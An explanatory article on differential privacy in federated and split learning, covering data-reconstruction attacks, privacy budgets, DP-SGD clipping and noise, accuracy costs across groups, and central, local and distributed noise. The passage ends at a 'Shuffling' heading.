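# Differential privacy noise in distributed training: what it costs in accuracy, and why the privacy delivered is hard to verify

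## What distributed training reveals and what a privacy budget promises

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much the output of a computation can reveal about any one piece of its input data. Engineers meet the limit by adding random noise. In distributed training, several parties that each hold private data, such as phones, hospitals or banks, train one machine-learning model together without pooling that data. Instead, they exchange intermediate values that each party computes from its own data during training. An observer can sometimes recover the data from these values. Noise makes that harder, but it also makes the model less accurate, by an amount that depends on who adds the noise, to which values, and over how many rounds. The operator usually announces the strength of the protection as a pair of numbers called the privacy budget, but outsiders have few good ways to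 check whether the running system keeps to it.

### What the parties exchange

In federated learning, a server coordinates training across many clients, the parties that hold the data. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for mobile phones, with the raw data staying on each phone. In each round, the server sends the current model to a random fraction of the clients. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the results, giving more weight to clients with more examples, and the average becomes the model for the next round. In the simplest version, the client does no training and returns only a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the model's error would respond to a small change in each parameter.

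Each participant in distributed training shares a gradient computed from its data. McMahan and colleagues noted that for a model whose input is the set of words a user has typed, the non-zero entries of the gradient reveal those words. Gradients from neural networks can reveal nearly as much. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi (2026), in *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning*, give the arithmetic for a network whose first layer is fully connected, meaning that every neuron in it takes a weighted sum of the whole input x and adds a constant, the bias. If c is the rate at which the error changes with that sum, the gradient for the neuron's weights is c times x, and the gradient for its bias is c. Dividing the first by the second gives x, the exact input.

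A batch's gradient adds up the contributions of all its examples, so the division works only at a neuron that a single example activates. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recover those examples first and subtract their contributions from the gradient. This leaves only one example's contribution at other neurons, and the process repeats. In their tests, a server that only observed one round of honest training recovered 94–100% of the images in batches of up to 128 from ImageNet, a standard image collection.

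Results like this do not apply to every model. Many modern image networks do not begin with a fully connected layer. To attack those, an attacker has to guess an input, compute its gradient, and adjust the guess until that gradient matches the observed one. Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, ran strong versions of this attack on current image classifiers and object detectors. They judged reconstruction improbable in modern configurations when the server follows the protocol, even if the gradient came from a single image. Their conclusion covers only images and excludes attackers who already have a good statistical picture of the clients' data. One of their detectors also became vulnerable when clients ran it in a different mode during training.

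How much private data distributed training exposes depends on details that a hospital's lawyers probably can't assess, and that uncertainty can hinder a project. Valadi and colleagues describe a Swedish pilot in which two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict readmission after heart failure. The national privacy regulator concluded that the local model weights might contain sensitive information that an attacker could extract, and the project got no extension.

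Split learning divides the network between a client and a server. In Gupta and Raskar's method (*Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents*, 2018), the client runs the first few layers on its data and sends their outputs, called activations, to the server with the correct labels. The server runs the remaining layers, measures the error, and works backwards through its own layers. It then returns the gradient for the activations, which the client uses to update its layers. The server receives separate activations for each example, whereas a federated server receives one update that sums over many examples.

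Gupta and Raskar still thought reconstruction would be extremely hard. They argued that the server would need the parameters of the client's layers to invert the activations, and that a layer of 4,096 neurons has so many equivalent orderings that trying one per second would take longer than the age of the universe. This argument holds only if those parameters are secret, but a client that adapts an existing language model usually starts from weights that anyone can download. Politis and Pappas (2026), in *What Gradients Add to Text Leakage in Split Language Models*, split GPT-2, a small older language model, after the sixth of its twelve layers and gave their attacker only the published weights and 32 public documents. The attacker recovered 94.20% of the client's tokens (words or pieces of words) from the activations alone. With the returned gradients as well, it recovered 97.38%, and the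 share of 32-token passages it rebuilt without a mistake rose much more, from 13.71% to 37.77%.

Keeping the labels local may not hide them either. Gradients for examples of the same class tend to point in similar directions, and *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes attacks that group gradients by direction to recover the labels.

Existing protocols can encrypt the exchange so that the server cannot read individual contributions, but the finished model still depends on the data. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of methods that combine cryptography with differential privacy, points out that however securely the parties train a model, it remains open to membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a given record was in the training data. *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data* (Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor, 2026) adds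 an intermediate case, in which someone who watches the averaged model change from round to round can learn when data with a certain property first appeared. Differential privacy can protect against any of these observers, provided the noise is added before the observer looks.

### The definition, and a guessing game

Take a randomised algorithm A, for example an entire training run with noise in it, and let its output be everything the observer gets to see. Take two datasets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them has one extra record. The algorithm is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

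P[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which one record can change the probability of any outcome, and delta (δ) is a small additive allowance. Smaller values mean more privacy. If both were zero, the output would not depend on the data, so the model would learn nothing from it.

*An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) notes that an algorithm which picks one of n records at random and publishes it in full satisfies the definition of differential privacy with δ = 1/n. Because such an algorithm is clearly not private, the usual advice is to set δ far below 1/n.

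The inequality is easier to judge as a game. An attacker knows every record in the dataset except one, sees the output, and has to say whether that last record was present. The attacker can go wrong by a false alarm (saying "present" when it was absent) or by a miss (saying "absent" when it was present). As Sarwate and colleagues explain, the definition is equivalent to a floor under these two error rates:

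false alarm rate + e^ε · miss rate ≥ 1 − δ

and the same with the two rates exchanged. Leave δ aside and set ε to 1. An attacker who tolerates false alarms 5% of the time can then detect at most about 14% of the records that really were present. At ε = 8 the floor has almost vanished: the guarantee would permit an attacker with 1% false alarms to detect 99.97% of them.

By Bayes' rule, the attacker's odds in the game after seeing the output equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities in the definition. When δ is zero, that ratio is at most e^ε. The table applies this bound to an attacker who initially gives the record a 50% chance of being in the data and to one who gives it a 0.1% chance.

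| ε | Odds rise by at most a factor of | Belief that started at 50% can reach | Belief that started at 0.1% can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | about 3,000 | 99.97% | 75% |
| 20 | about 485 million | practically 100% | 99.9998% |

Because the privacy guarantee depends exponentially on ε, raising ε from 2 to 8 weakens it far more than it might appear. An ε of 1 is a strong guarantee for anyone, while an ε of 20, taken literally, is almost no guarantee.

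These are worst-case limits over every possible dataset and output, and an attacker may not get near them. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) gives an example in which the odds move by the full factor only for some draws of the noise; for others they stay the same or move against the attacker. The difference matters for machine learning, which uses values of ε from the part of the table where the limits are high. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), a practical guide from Google, puts the customary ε below 1 for simple database statistics and at up to 10 for deep learning. At the upper end of that range, any confidence in the protection has to rest partly on how well real attacks do, which the definition doesn't cover.

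### What counts as one record

So far "record" has been left vague. What the guarantee protects as a single piece is its privacy unit, and an ε means little until the operator names it. For a keyboard model that learns from messages, the two most common choices come to this:

- Example-level: the output would look much the same without any one of your messages.
- User-level: the output would look much the same without any of your messages.

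A user-level guarantee is far stronger than an example-level one for someone who typed thousands of examples. An example-level guarantee implies only a much weaker user-level one. If nobody contributes more than k examples, ε grows to kε and δ to k·e^(kε)·δ. Ponomareva and colleagues take a cap of 20 examples per user and an example-level guarantee of ε = 2 with δ = 10⁻²⁴. The user-level guarantee is then ε = 40 with δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶, and an ε of 40 is beyond the last row of the table above. They suggest using methods that protect users directly, or a lower cap. In a federation of hospitals, the protected unit could also be all the data one hospital holds.

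A smaller problem is that "differ by one record" has two meanings. Some guarantees compare datasets with and without a record, as here, while others compare datasets with one record replaced by another. For the same ε, the replacement version is roughly twice as strong, so two published values of ε may not be comparable even when the unit is the same.

### Losses add up, and later computation is free

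A federated run may publish a new averaged model hundreds or thousands of times. These models are based on overlapping data, and an attacker can combine them all. The total privacy loss can still be bounded, because several differentially private outputs taken together are also differentially private, with a larger budget. This property is called composition. In the simplest bound, the epsilons and deltas add, so a thousand rounds at ε = 0.1 each would come to ε = 100.

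That sum greatly overestimates the privacy loss for most training runs. Sarwate and colleagues define the privacy loss of an output as the logarithm of the probability ratio in the guessing game. Because the ratios from independent releases multiply, their losses add. The loss is random, and since some outputs point the attacker to the wrong answer, losses partly cancel over many rounds. Accounting methods such as zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) use this cancellation to give much smaller provable totals for the same noise.

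Post-processing is the other property that training relies on. Once an output is differentially private, no computation on it can weaken the guarantee unless that computation uses the private data again. This holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. If the gradients carry enough noise, the model that a server builds from them has the same protection, and so does every answer the model later gives. But the noise doesn't protect anything seen before it is added. A server that collects updates without noise and adds noise before publishing the model protects the clients from the model's users, but not from the server itself.

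### Three different numbers

When an operator says that a model has ε = 2, the figure comes from a proof that the algorithm's privacy loss cannot exceed 2. This upper bound is the stated budget. The delivered budget is the true privacy loss of the program that ran, and nobody can measure it directly. If the proof is correct and the program does what the proof assumes, the delivered budget is at most the stated one, and it may be well below it because proven bounds are often loose.

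Neither condition can be taken for granted. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) lists errors in differential privacy software, including wrong calculations of how much one record can change a result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) reports bugs in implementations of DP-SGD, the standard algorithm for training with noise. The second paper's wider list covers bugs in other private software too, and some of the bugs on it broke the guarantee completely. A program with such a bug still trains normally and produces a normal-looking model.

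An audit puts a lower bound on the delivered ε by actually playing the guessing game. Suppose an auditor's attack detects half of the records that were present, with 1% false alarms. No algorithm with an ε under ln(0.50/0.01), about 3.9, allows that (again ignoring δ), so apart from statistical error, the delivered ε is at least 3.9 and a stated budget of 2 is false. If the attack detects only 2% at the same false alarm rate, the lower bound drops to about 0.7. That result is equally consistent with a delivered ε of 2 or 40, because the attack may have been a poor one.

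## Clipping and noise in one training step

Every stated privacy budget for a trained model starts from a calculation about a single training step, usually a step of differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) put DP-SGD into the form that most later work uses. The method limits each example's influence at every step. Training normally and adding noise to the finished parameters would be simpler, but nobody has a tight bound on how far one example can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model.

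### The algorithm

With N training examples, one step of DP-SGD goes like this:

1. Pick each example independently with probability B/N, so that the batch holds B examples on average.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Measure the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). If it is longer than a fixed limit C, the clipping norm, scale it down to length C. Leave shorter gradients alone.
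4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B and move the parameters a small distance against the result.

Written in one line, with θ for the parameters, gᵢ for the gradient of example i and η for the learning rate, the step is

θ ← θ − (η/B) · [ Σ gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C) + Gaussian noise(0, σ²C²) ]

Adding or removing one example changes the sum by a vector no longer than C. The attacker in the guessing game must therefore detect a shift of at most C against noise with standard deviation σC. Doubling C doubles both, so the choice of C has no effect on privacy. The guarantee depends on the noise multiplier σ, the sampling probability and the number of steps. Random sampling helps because the attacker doesn't know whether the example took part in a given step. The proof assumes that each example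 is picked independently, but many programs shuffle the data and cut it into batches instead. Everything after the noise is post-processing, so any optimizer can use the noisy gradient without further privacy loss.

Ordinary training often clips gradients too, for stability, but clipping the average gradient is usually enough. DP-SGD has to clip each example's gradient separately, which can be slow. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) report that one private pass over 60,000 nature photographs took 3.5 hours, while 30 ordinary passes took 8 hours.

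DP-FedAvg, the federated version, clips each client's contribution rather than each example's. Each client trains locally for one or more passes, then subtracts the model it received from the model it ended with. The algorithm scales this difference down to length C if it is longer, sums the differences from all the clients in the round, and adds noise as before. Because the same limit applies to a user with ten thousand messages and a user with ten, the guarantee is user-level, or hospital-level if the clients are hospitals.

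### What clipping distorts

The noise averages zero, so it partly cancels over many steps, but clipping causes a systematic error, called clipping bias, because the same kinds of example tend to have long gradients at every step. Suppose nine examples have gradients of length 1 pointing left, and a tenth has a gradient of length 12 pointing right. The true sum has length 3 and points right. With C = 1, the clipped sum has length 8 and points left.

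Much of clipping's effect is harmless, though. If all the gradients pointed the same way, clipping would only shorten the step, and a higher learning rate would restore it. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average clipped gradient equals the true gradient multiplied by a positive factor, plus a remainder that can change its direction. The remainder divided by that factor is at most a constant times the smaller of s and s²/C, where s measures how widely the individual gradients spread around their mean. Clipping therefore does little damage when the gradients are similar, but when they differ widely, the bias can remain however much data the operator collects.

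### How long the noise is

After the division by B, each coordinate of the noise has standard deviation σC/B. For a model with d parameters, the squared length of the noise vector is the sum of d squared coordinates, about d·(σC/B)². Its length is therefore

noise length ≈ σ · C · √d / B

The signal is an average of clipped gradients, each of length at most C, so its length is also at most C. It is usually much shorter because gradients from different examples partly cancel. The ratio of the noise to the largest possible signal is σ√d/B, which does not depend on C.

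*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a language model with about one billion parameters that Google trained from scratch with DP-SGD. The noise multiplier σ was 0.614 and the expected batch size was 517,989 sequences. Multiplying σ by the square root of a billion, about 31,600, and dividing by the batch size gives a noise length of about 0.04 C. The table compares that run with other sizes at the same σ.

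| Trained parameters | Batch size | Length of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 517,989 | 0.04 C |
| 1 billion | 1,024 | 19 C |
| 10 million | 1,024 | 1.9 C |
| 10 million | 100 | 19 C |

The last row has the dimensions of a federated experiment in which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a 10-million-parameter language model on data from 80,000 Reddit users, with 100 users taking part in each round. In the federated version, B is the number of clients in a round, so a federation of ten hospitals cannot have a B above ten. For the Reddit model, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used much weaker noise than the table is based on and accepted an ε above the limit of 10 they had set for their other experiments.

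Training can still work when the noise is 19 times longer than the signal. Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026), in *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, regard noise that outweighs the signal as inevitable in large models, but note that training can still produce something useful. This is possible because the noise spreads evenly over all d directions, while the gradient is concentrated in relatively few. Along any one direction fixed in advance, the noise is about σC/B, which is 0.0006 C in the second row of the table. Over many steps, the signal accumulates along its own directions and the noise there partly cancels.

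The noise in the other directions still does harm because it pushes the parameters away from good values. For a smooth loss function (the measure of error that training reduces), progress from the signal grows in proportion to the learning rate, while damage from the noise grows with the square of the learning rate. A lower learning rate therefore limits the damage, but training then needs more steps, and each step uses up some privacy.

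### Larger batches, fewer parameters, public data

A larger batch divides the same noise by a larger number. The comparison between the first two rows of the table is a little unfair, because a smaller batch uses each example less often, which allows a smaller σ for the same ε. Abadi and colleagues proved that, within a certain range of settings, the σ required for a fixed number of steps is proportional to B, so σ/B stays constant. Outside that range, σ falls much more slowly than B. If a run like VaultGemma's shrank its batch five hundredfold, it could not cut σ by anything close to the same factor.

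Large batches require a lot of computing power. The VaultGemma team shortened its training sequences to 1,024 tokens partly so that it could use large batches, and each update combined 64 rounds of gradients from 2,048 chips. Gaponov and colleagues found in tests on an image classifier and a small GPT model that the best batch size with differential privacy was 10 to 100 times the best size without it.

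This advice changes when the operator can make only a fixed number of passes over the data, because doubling the batch size then halves the number of steps. Rehn, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *On Optimal Hyperparameters for Differentially Private Deep Transfer Learning*, using pretrained image models. On one dataset, training needed at least about 20 steps to do well, whatever the number of passes. At tight privacy budgets, the noise accumulated over the whole run, σ times the square root of the number of steps, hardly changed across a wide range of batch sizes. Moderate batches then worked better than very large ones because they allowed more steps for nearly the same total noise.

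Another way to shorten the noise is to train fewer parameters. Rehn and colleagues froze most of each pretrained model and trained only 0.5–1.5% of it. Noise length is proportional to √d, so training 1% of the parameters cuts it to a tenth. The effect on accuracy is harder to predict. When Abadi and colleagues widened a small network for handwritten digits, its accuracy didn't fall, even though the extra parameters made the noise longer. They suggested that larger networks may tolerate noise better.

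Public pretraining lets the operator freeze most of the model, and it leaves less to learn in the private phase, which starts from useful features. Abadi and colleagues used it in 2016, when they took the early layers of an image classifier from a network trained on a public dataset and trained only the later layers privately. Rehn and colleagues add that a stronger pretrained model generally has shorter gradients on the private task, which permits a smaller clipping threshold C and therefore less noise.

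If a model is trained on public text without differential privacy and then trained privately, the guarantee covers only the private phase. The model may memorise personal information from the public text, and later private training does not erase it. The VaultGemma team therefore trained its model privately from the start.

### A floor from theory

Some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable for any private algorithm. Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, established how much for convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and has no false minima. They also assumed that the parameters stay in a bounded region and that no example's loss can change too quickly as the parameters move. Scale the problem so that both limits equal 1, and let n be the number of examples. In the worst case, the average training loss of any (ε, δ)-private algorithm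 then exceeds the best achievable loss by at least a constant times

√d / (nε)

as long as this is below 1 and δ is small. They also gave a noisy version of gradient descent that reaches the bound up to logarithmic factors, so no method can do much better in general.

Ignoring constants, a model with a million parameters needs about 100,000 examples at ε = 1 to bring the excess down to 0.01. Halving ε doubles the data required, and so does quadrupling the number of parameters. If the loss curves upward strongly everywhere, the floor is lower, about d/(n²ε²). These bounds assume a trusted party that sees the raw data and adds the noise once. If each client adds its own noise instead, the excess grows by roughly another factor of √n.

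Bassily and colleagues proved the bound even for linear losses, so it doesn't depend on the model being complicated. But it is a worst-case result. Every private algorithm has at least this much error on some dataset, though the error on a dataset of real photographs may be much smaller. The bound also doesn't apply directly to deep networks, whose losses are not convex.

Theory for deep networks is weaker. Gaponov and colleagues give an upper bound for non-convex training in which the average length of the gradient falls to about the square root of √d/(nε), plus a term for the clipping bias that more data does not reduce. A short gradient shows that training has nearly stopped changing the model, but the model may still be poor. Their proof requires the noise, after averaging over recent steps, to be well below the clipping norm. None of their experiments with the optimizer in their title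 met that condition, yet the optimizer still trained competitive models. The theory is therefore much better for predicting how the accuracy loss scales with data, parameters and ε than for predicting the accuracy a particular network will reach.

### Choosing the clipping norm

Because C has no effect on privacy, the operator can choose it for accuracy alone. A larger C preserves more of each gradient but also adds more noise. Abadi and colleagues recommended setting C to the median length of the unclipped gradients over the course of training.

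Rehn and colleagues worked out the trade-off for a single batch. Let G be the sum of all the gradients longer than C, and let U be the sum of the same gradients after rescaling each to length 1. Clipping replaces G by C·U, so the expected squared error of the noisy sum is

‖C·U − G‖² + σ²C²d

The first term is the squared clipping bias and the second is the noise variance. Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

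C = (U · G) / (U · U + σ²d)

unless the best C happens to equal the length of one of the gradients. An operator can't simply compute this, since U and G come from the private data and change at every step. But the formula does suggest that stronger noise calls for a smaller C.

In their experiments, however, a larger C usually gave better accuracy at tighter privacy budgets. This happens because noise slows learning, so more examples stay badly fitted and keep long gradients, which makes G larger. If the increase in G outweighs the growth of σ²d, the best C goes up. A C chosen in a trial run without noise, as Ponomareva and colleagues suggest, therefore works only when the noise does not make the task much harder.

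Rehn and colleagues also treat clipping as a change in how much each example counts. An example keeps its full weight if its gradient is shorter than C. Otherwise, its weight is multiplied by C divided by the gradient's length. A small C therefore gives relatively more weight to examples the model already handles well. In their tests on scene photographs, a larger C recovered much of the accuracy lost on the hardest classes and slightly reduced accuracy on the easy ones.

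### Which groups lose the most

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov still provide the clearest demonstration of unequal accuracy losses. They cut the number of 8s in a set of handwritten digits from 5,851 to 500, leaving about 6,000 examples of each other digit. Compared with ordinary training, DP-SGD with ε = 6.23 lowered accuracy from 97% to 77% on the 8s, but only from 99% to 98% on the 2s.

They then tested clipping and noise separately. Accuracy on the 8s was 93% with either one alone, a drop of 4 points, but using both lowered it by 20 points. Without clipping, gradients from the 8s were long enough to stand out from the noise. Without noise, even short gradients could move the parts of the network that no other digit used. With both, clipping shortened the 8s' gradients to length 1, which was too small to stand out from the noise. After 60 passes over the data, their average length before clipping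 was still about 110, compared with 11 for the common digits. Further training used up more of the privacy budget without closing the gap.

They found the same pattern for darker-skinned faces in gender classification and for tweets in African-American English. In the federated Reddit model, clipping applied to each user's entire update. Private training reduced accuracy for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words and raised it for users with extremely small vocabularies. Simple texts produce small updates that point in similar directions, so clipping shrinks them little and their sum stands out from the noise.

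Some of this accuracy gap between groups might come from poor tuning. De Oliveira and colleagues argued in 2023 that the gap need not appear if the operator tunes settings such as the learning rate for the private model instead of copying them from an ordinary one. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Private and Fair Machine Learning* on six datasets, mostly at ε = 5. With copied settings, private training lowered overall accuracy on all six and widened the gap on four. Tuning for the private model raised overall accuracy on every dataset. It narrowed the gap on three, but made no significant difference to it on the face images and the handwritten digits. The results also depended on the measure of fairness. On one dataset of income records, the gap in accuracy widened while the gap in another standard performance score did not.

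Groups commonly lose unequal amounts of accuracy, but an operator can't predict a group's loss from its size alone. Demelius and colleagues cite earlier work in which an over-represented group lost more accuracy because its gradients were longer on average. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis of small networks, traces the inequality to differences in the strength of each group's features, to clipping, and to imbalance in the data, which is the only one of the three that collecting more data from a rare group addresses.

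### Letting the clipping norm adapt

Gradient lengths change during training, so a fixed C may suit the beginning but not the end. Adaptive clipping adjusts C as training proceeds. The best-known version, which Andrew and colleagues introduced for federated learning in 2021, is designed to keep C at a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths, such as the median. At each step, the algorithm counts the gradients longer than C and adds noise to the count. It raises C if the resulting fraction is above the target and lowers C if it is below.

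The count is computed from private data, so it uses a small part of the privacy budget. In *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping*, Zhao, Rehn and colleagues (2025) gave the count a noise multiplier ten times that of the gradients. By their formula for combining the two, the gradients then need only about 0.5% more noise to keep the total budget the same.

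The larger problem is that C can collapse, as Zhao and colleagues show in a simple example without noise. An algorithm estimates the mean of a dataset in which 60% of the points are 0 and 40% are 1, so the right answer is 0.4. Each point's gradient is its distance from the current estimate. With the median as the target, C settles near the length of the majority's gradients, and clipping cuts the minority's gradients to about the same length. Every point then has about the same effect on the estimate, and because most points are 0, the estimate moves towards 0. That shortens the majority's gradients, which lowers C, and the process continues until the estimate reaches 0.

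Their remedy is to set a minimum value for C. On two image datasets, one with a rare class and one with classes that look alike, this raised accuracy on the worst class by more than 10 percentage points compared with adaptive clipping without a minimum, and by 5 points compared with a well-tuned constant C. A minimum of 0.1 worked nearly as well as a tuned one in all their experiments.

A fixed quantile target can also leave a clipping bias that never disappears, as an example in *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) shows. The paper proves that a suitable schedule of changing quantiles avoids this bias when there is no privacy noise. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* (2026) reports that the best quantile differs so much between datasets with extreme values that no single choice works well for all of them.

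Other methods adapt more than one number. According to *DP-MacAdam* (2026), AdaClip keeps a running estimate of the mean and spread of every coordinate. It subtracts the mean, divides by the spread, clips, adds noise and reverses the transformation, so coordinates that vary little receive little noise. The reduction in noise grows with the number of parameters. *Privately Clipping Heavy-Tailed Data* objects that AdaClip and a similar method use privacy budget on these estimates over many updates, and that they add settings which users tune without privacy. Some operators could avoid using this extra budget by measuring gradient lengths on public data, but they would need public data whose gradients resemble the private ones. The survey *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) includes this approach.

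## Who adds the noise: a trusted server, each client, or the clients together

DP-SGD adds noise to a sum of clipped contributions. In distributed training, those contributions come from many machines, so the operator has to decide where to add the noise. With central noise, a trusted server collects the clients' updates and adds noise once, to their sum. With local noise, each client adds enough noise to protect its own update before sending it. With distributed noise, each client adds a small share of the noise, and a cryptographic protocol called secure aggregation reveals only the sum to the server.

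The table compares the three for n clients, with clipping norm C and noise multiplier σ.

| Noise | What the server sees | What a client has to trust | Noise in each coordinate of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Every update, without noise | The server, to add the noise and keep the updates secret | σC/n |
| Local | Every update, with heavy noise | Only its own software | σC/√n |
| Distributed | The noisy sum | The cryptography, and enough other clients to add their shares | σC/n at best |

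In all three arrangements, the other clients and the model's eventual users see only models built from noisy sums.

### The root-n gap

The last column of the table follows from the rule that variances of independent noise add. A trusted server adds noise with standard deviation σC to the sum, then divides by n, which leaves σC/n. With local noise, every client adds noise with standard deviation σC, so the noise in the sum has variance nσ²C² and standard deviation √n·σC. Dividing by n leaves σC/√n, which is √n times the noise with a trusted server.

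In a round with 6,500 clients, that is a factor of about 81. For a model with a million parameters and σ = 1, the noise vector has a length of about 0.15C with central noise and 12C with local noise. To reduce the noise in the local average to the central level, the operator would need 6,500² clients, or about 42 million. The gap can be up to twice as large as this, because local guarantees usually use the replacement version of the definition, and two updates of length C can lie 2C apart.

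No local method can close the gap. Chan, Shi and Song (2012), in *Optimal Lower Bound for Differentially Private Multi-party Aggregation*, showed that the best possible error without a trusted party is about √n times the error with one. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) proves a similar bound for counting yes-or-no answers, though it weakens as the parties exchange more rounds of messages. The proof shows that the server receives much the same reports whether every client holds a 0 or about √n of the n clients hold a 1 and the rest hold a 0. Its answers must therefore be similar in both cases, so at least one will be wrong by about √n. For averages of vectors, which a training round computes, *General Gaussian Noise Mechanisms and Their Optimality for Unbiased Mean Estimation* (2023) shows that any unbiased local method has an error of at least a constant divided by √n at a fixed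 ε.

Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013), in *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, studied the slightly different problem of estimating a property of the population the clients come from. An estimate from n people has an error of about 1/√n even without privacy, so local noise makes a smaller difference when estimating a single number. When ε is below 1, it cuts the effective sample size from n to at most about ε²n. At ε = 0.5, for example, 6,500 people give an effective sample size of at most about 1,600. But for many problems with d numbers to estimate, the effective sample size falls to about ε²n/d, which is less than one for a million clients and a million parameters. Like the floor for central noise, this is a worst case, and real training can do better.

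Duchi and Rogers (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Locally Private Estimation via Communication Complexity*, extended the bounds to every value of ε and to protocols in which the server and clients exchange messages back and forth. When ε is above 1, the effective sample size grows only in proportion to ε, rather than ε².

Local noise can also hide common patterns, even in very large datasets. Capano and colleagues cite a Google telemetry system that failed to detect a signal shared by a million users, despite billions of reports.

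### Distributed noise, step by step

Secure aggregation typically works by masking. Each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. All arithmetic is modulo some number m, so results wrap around like hours on a clock. Suppose m is 100, two clients hold 7 and 12, and their shared mask is 58. The first sends 7 + 58 = 65, and the second sends 12 − 58 = −46, which wraps to 54. Each number alone looks random, but their sum is 119, which wraps to 19, the correct total.

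Masking of this kind needs whole numbers, while model updates and Gaussian noise are not whole numbers. Kairouz, Liu and Steinke (2021), in *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation*, worked out a full procedure:

1. The client clips its update to length C and divides it by a small grid step, so that one unit now stands for one step.
2. It applies a random rotation that all clients share. This spreads the update's length evenly over the coordinates, so that no single one is very large.
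3. It rounds each coordinate up or down at random, in such a way that the average comes out right. For example, 42.3 becomes 43 with probability 30% and 42 with probability 70%. If the rounded vector is too long, the client rounds again.
4. It adds whole-number noise to every coordinate, from a discrete version of the Gaussian distribution. In the original units, the standard deviation is about σC/√n.
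5. It reduces the result modulo m and passes it to secure aggregation.
6. The server receives the sum, reverses the rotation and multiplies by the grid step.

The n shares of noise have a total variance of n·(σ²C²/n) = σ²C², the same as if a trusted server had added the noise once. With 6,500 clients, each share has only 1/81 of the standard deviation that local noise would need, so it does little to protect a single update. Until the sum is complete, the clients' privacy depends on the cryptography. An attacker with unlimited computing power could break the cryptography, but a realistic attacker's chance of success is so small that it adds practically nothing to δ.

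A coarser grid increases the rounding error, but a finer one turns the updates into larger whole numbers, whose sum may pass the limit and wrap around, which can turn a large positive value into a large negative one. More bits per coordinate reduce both problems but increase the upload. Kairouz and colleagues found that 16 bits were enough to nearly match central noise when averaging vectors. For their next-word model of about 4 million parameters, that is about 8 megabytes per client per round. With 12 bits, a model that predicted tags for Stack Overflow questions failed to train at every budget they tried except the loosest, ε = 15.

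The sum of several discrete Gaussians is also not quite a discrete Gaussian. The difference is negligible when each share is a few grid steps wide, but it can matter when many clients add very small shares. Capano and colleagues prefer Skellam noise, the difference between two random counts, because its sums are exactly Skellam. They cite a case with 10,000 clients, each adding noise half a grid step wide, in which the provable privacy loss was a million times larger for the discrete Gaussian.

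### Missing, colluding and fake clients

The noise in the sum is only as large as the shares that arrive. A phone that loses its connection takes its share with it. Clients that collude with an attacker do send theirs, but they know what they added and can subtract it from the published sum. To tolerate s dropouts and t colluders, each client has to raise the variance of its share from σ²C²/n to

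σ²C² / (n − t − s)

With 100 clients, allowing for 10 dropouts and 40 colluders doubles the variance of the total noise if everyone turns out to be honest and stays online, which raises its standard deviation by about 41%. A client that trusts nobody else has to assume 99 colluders and add as much noise as it would with local noise.

Several servers can avoid this penalty by generating the noise jointly under encryption, so that none of them knows the noise and the full amount is added only once. Capano and colleagues timed a federated round with 100 clients at 3.11 seconds with jointly generated noise, compared with 0.25 seconds with noise shares from the clients.

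A dishonest server can cause a worse problem by running fake clients (a Sybil attack). The server knows everything these clients contribute, so it can subtract it from the sum. If nearly all the clients in a round are fake, what remains is one real update with its own small share of noise. In *Confidential Federated Computations*, Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024) call this a major continuing challenge for secure aggregation. Central noise doesn't have this weakness if the party adding it is honest, because the full amount protects each client even when all the others are fake.

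Checks on who takes part can limit the damage. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, McMillan and colleagues, 2023) describes an Apple design in which devices prove anonymously that they are genuine and can contribute only once per collection. If an attacker still controls half the contributions, the privacy loss grows by a factor of about √2.

### Shuffling

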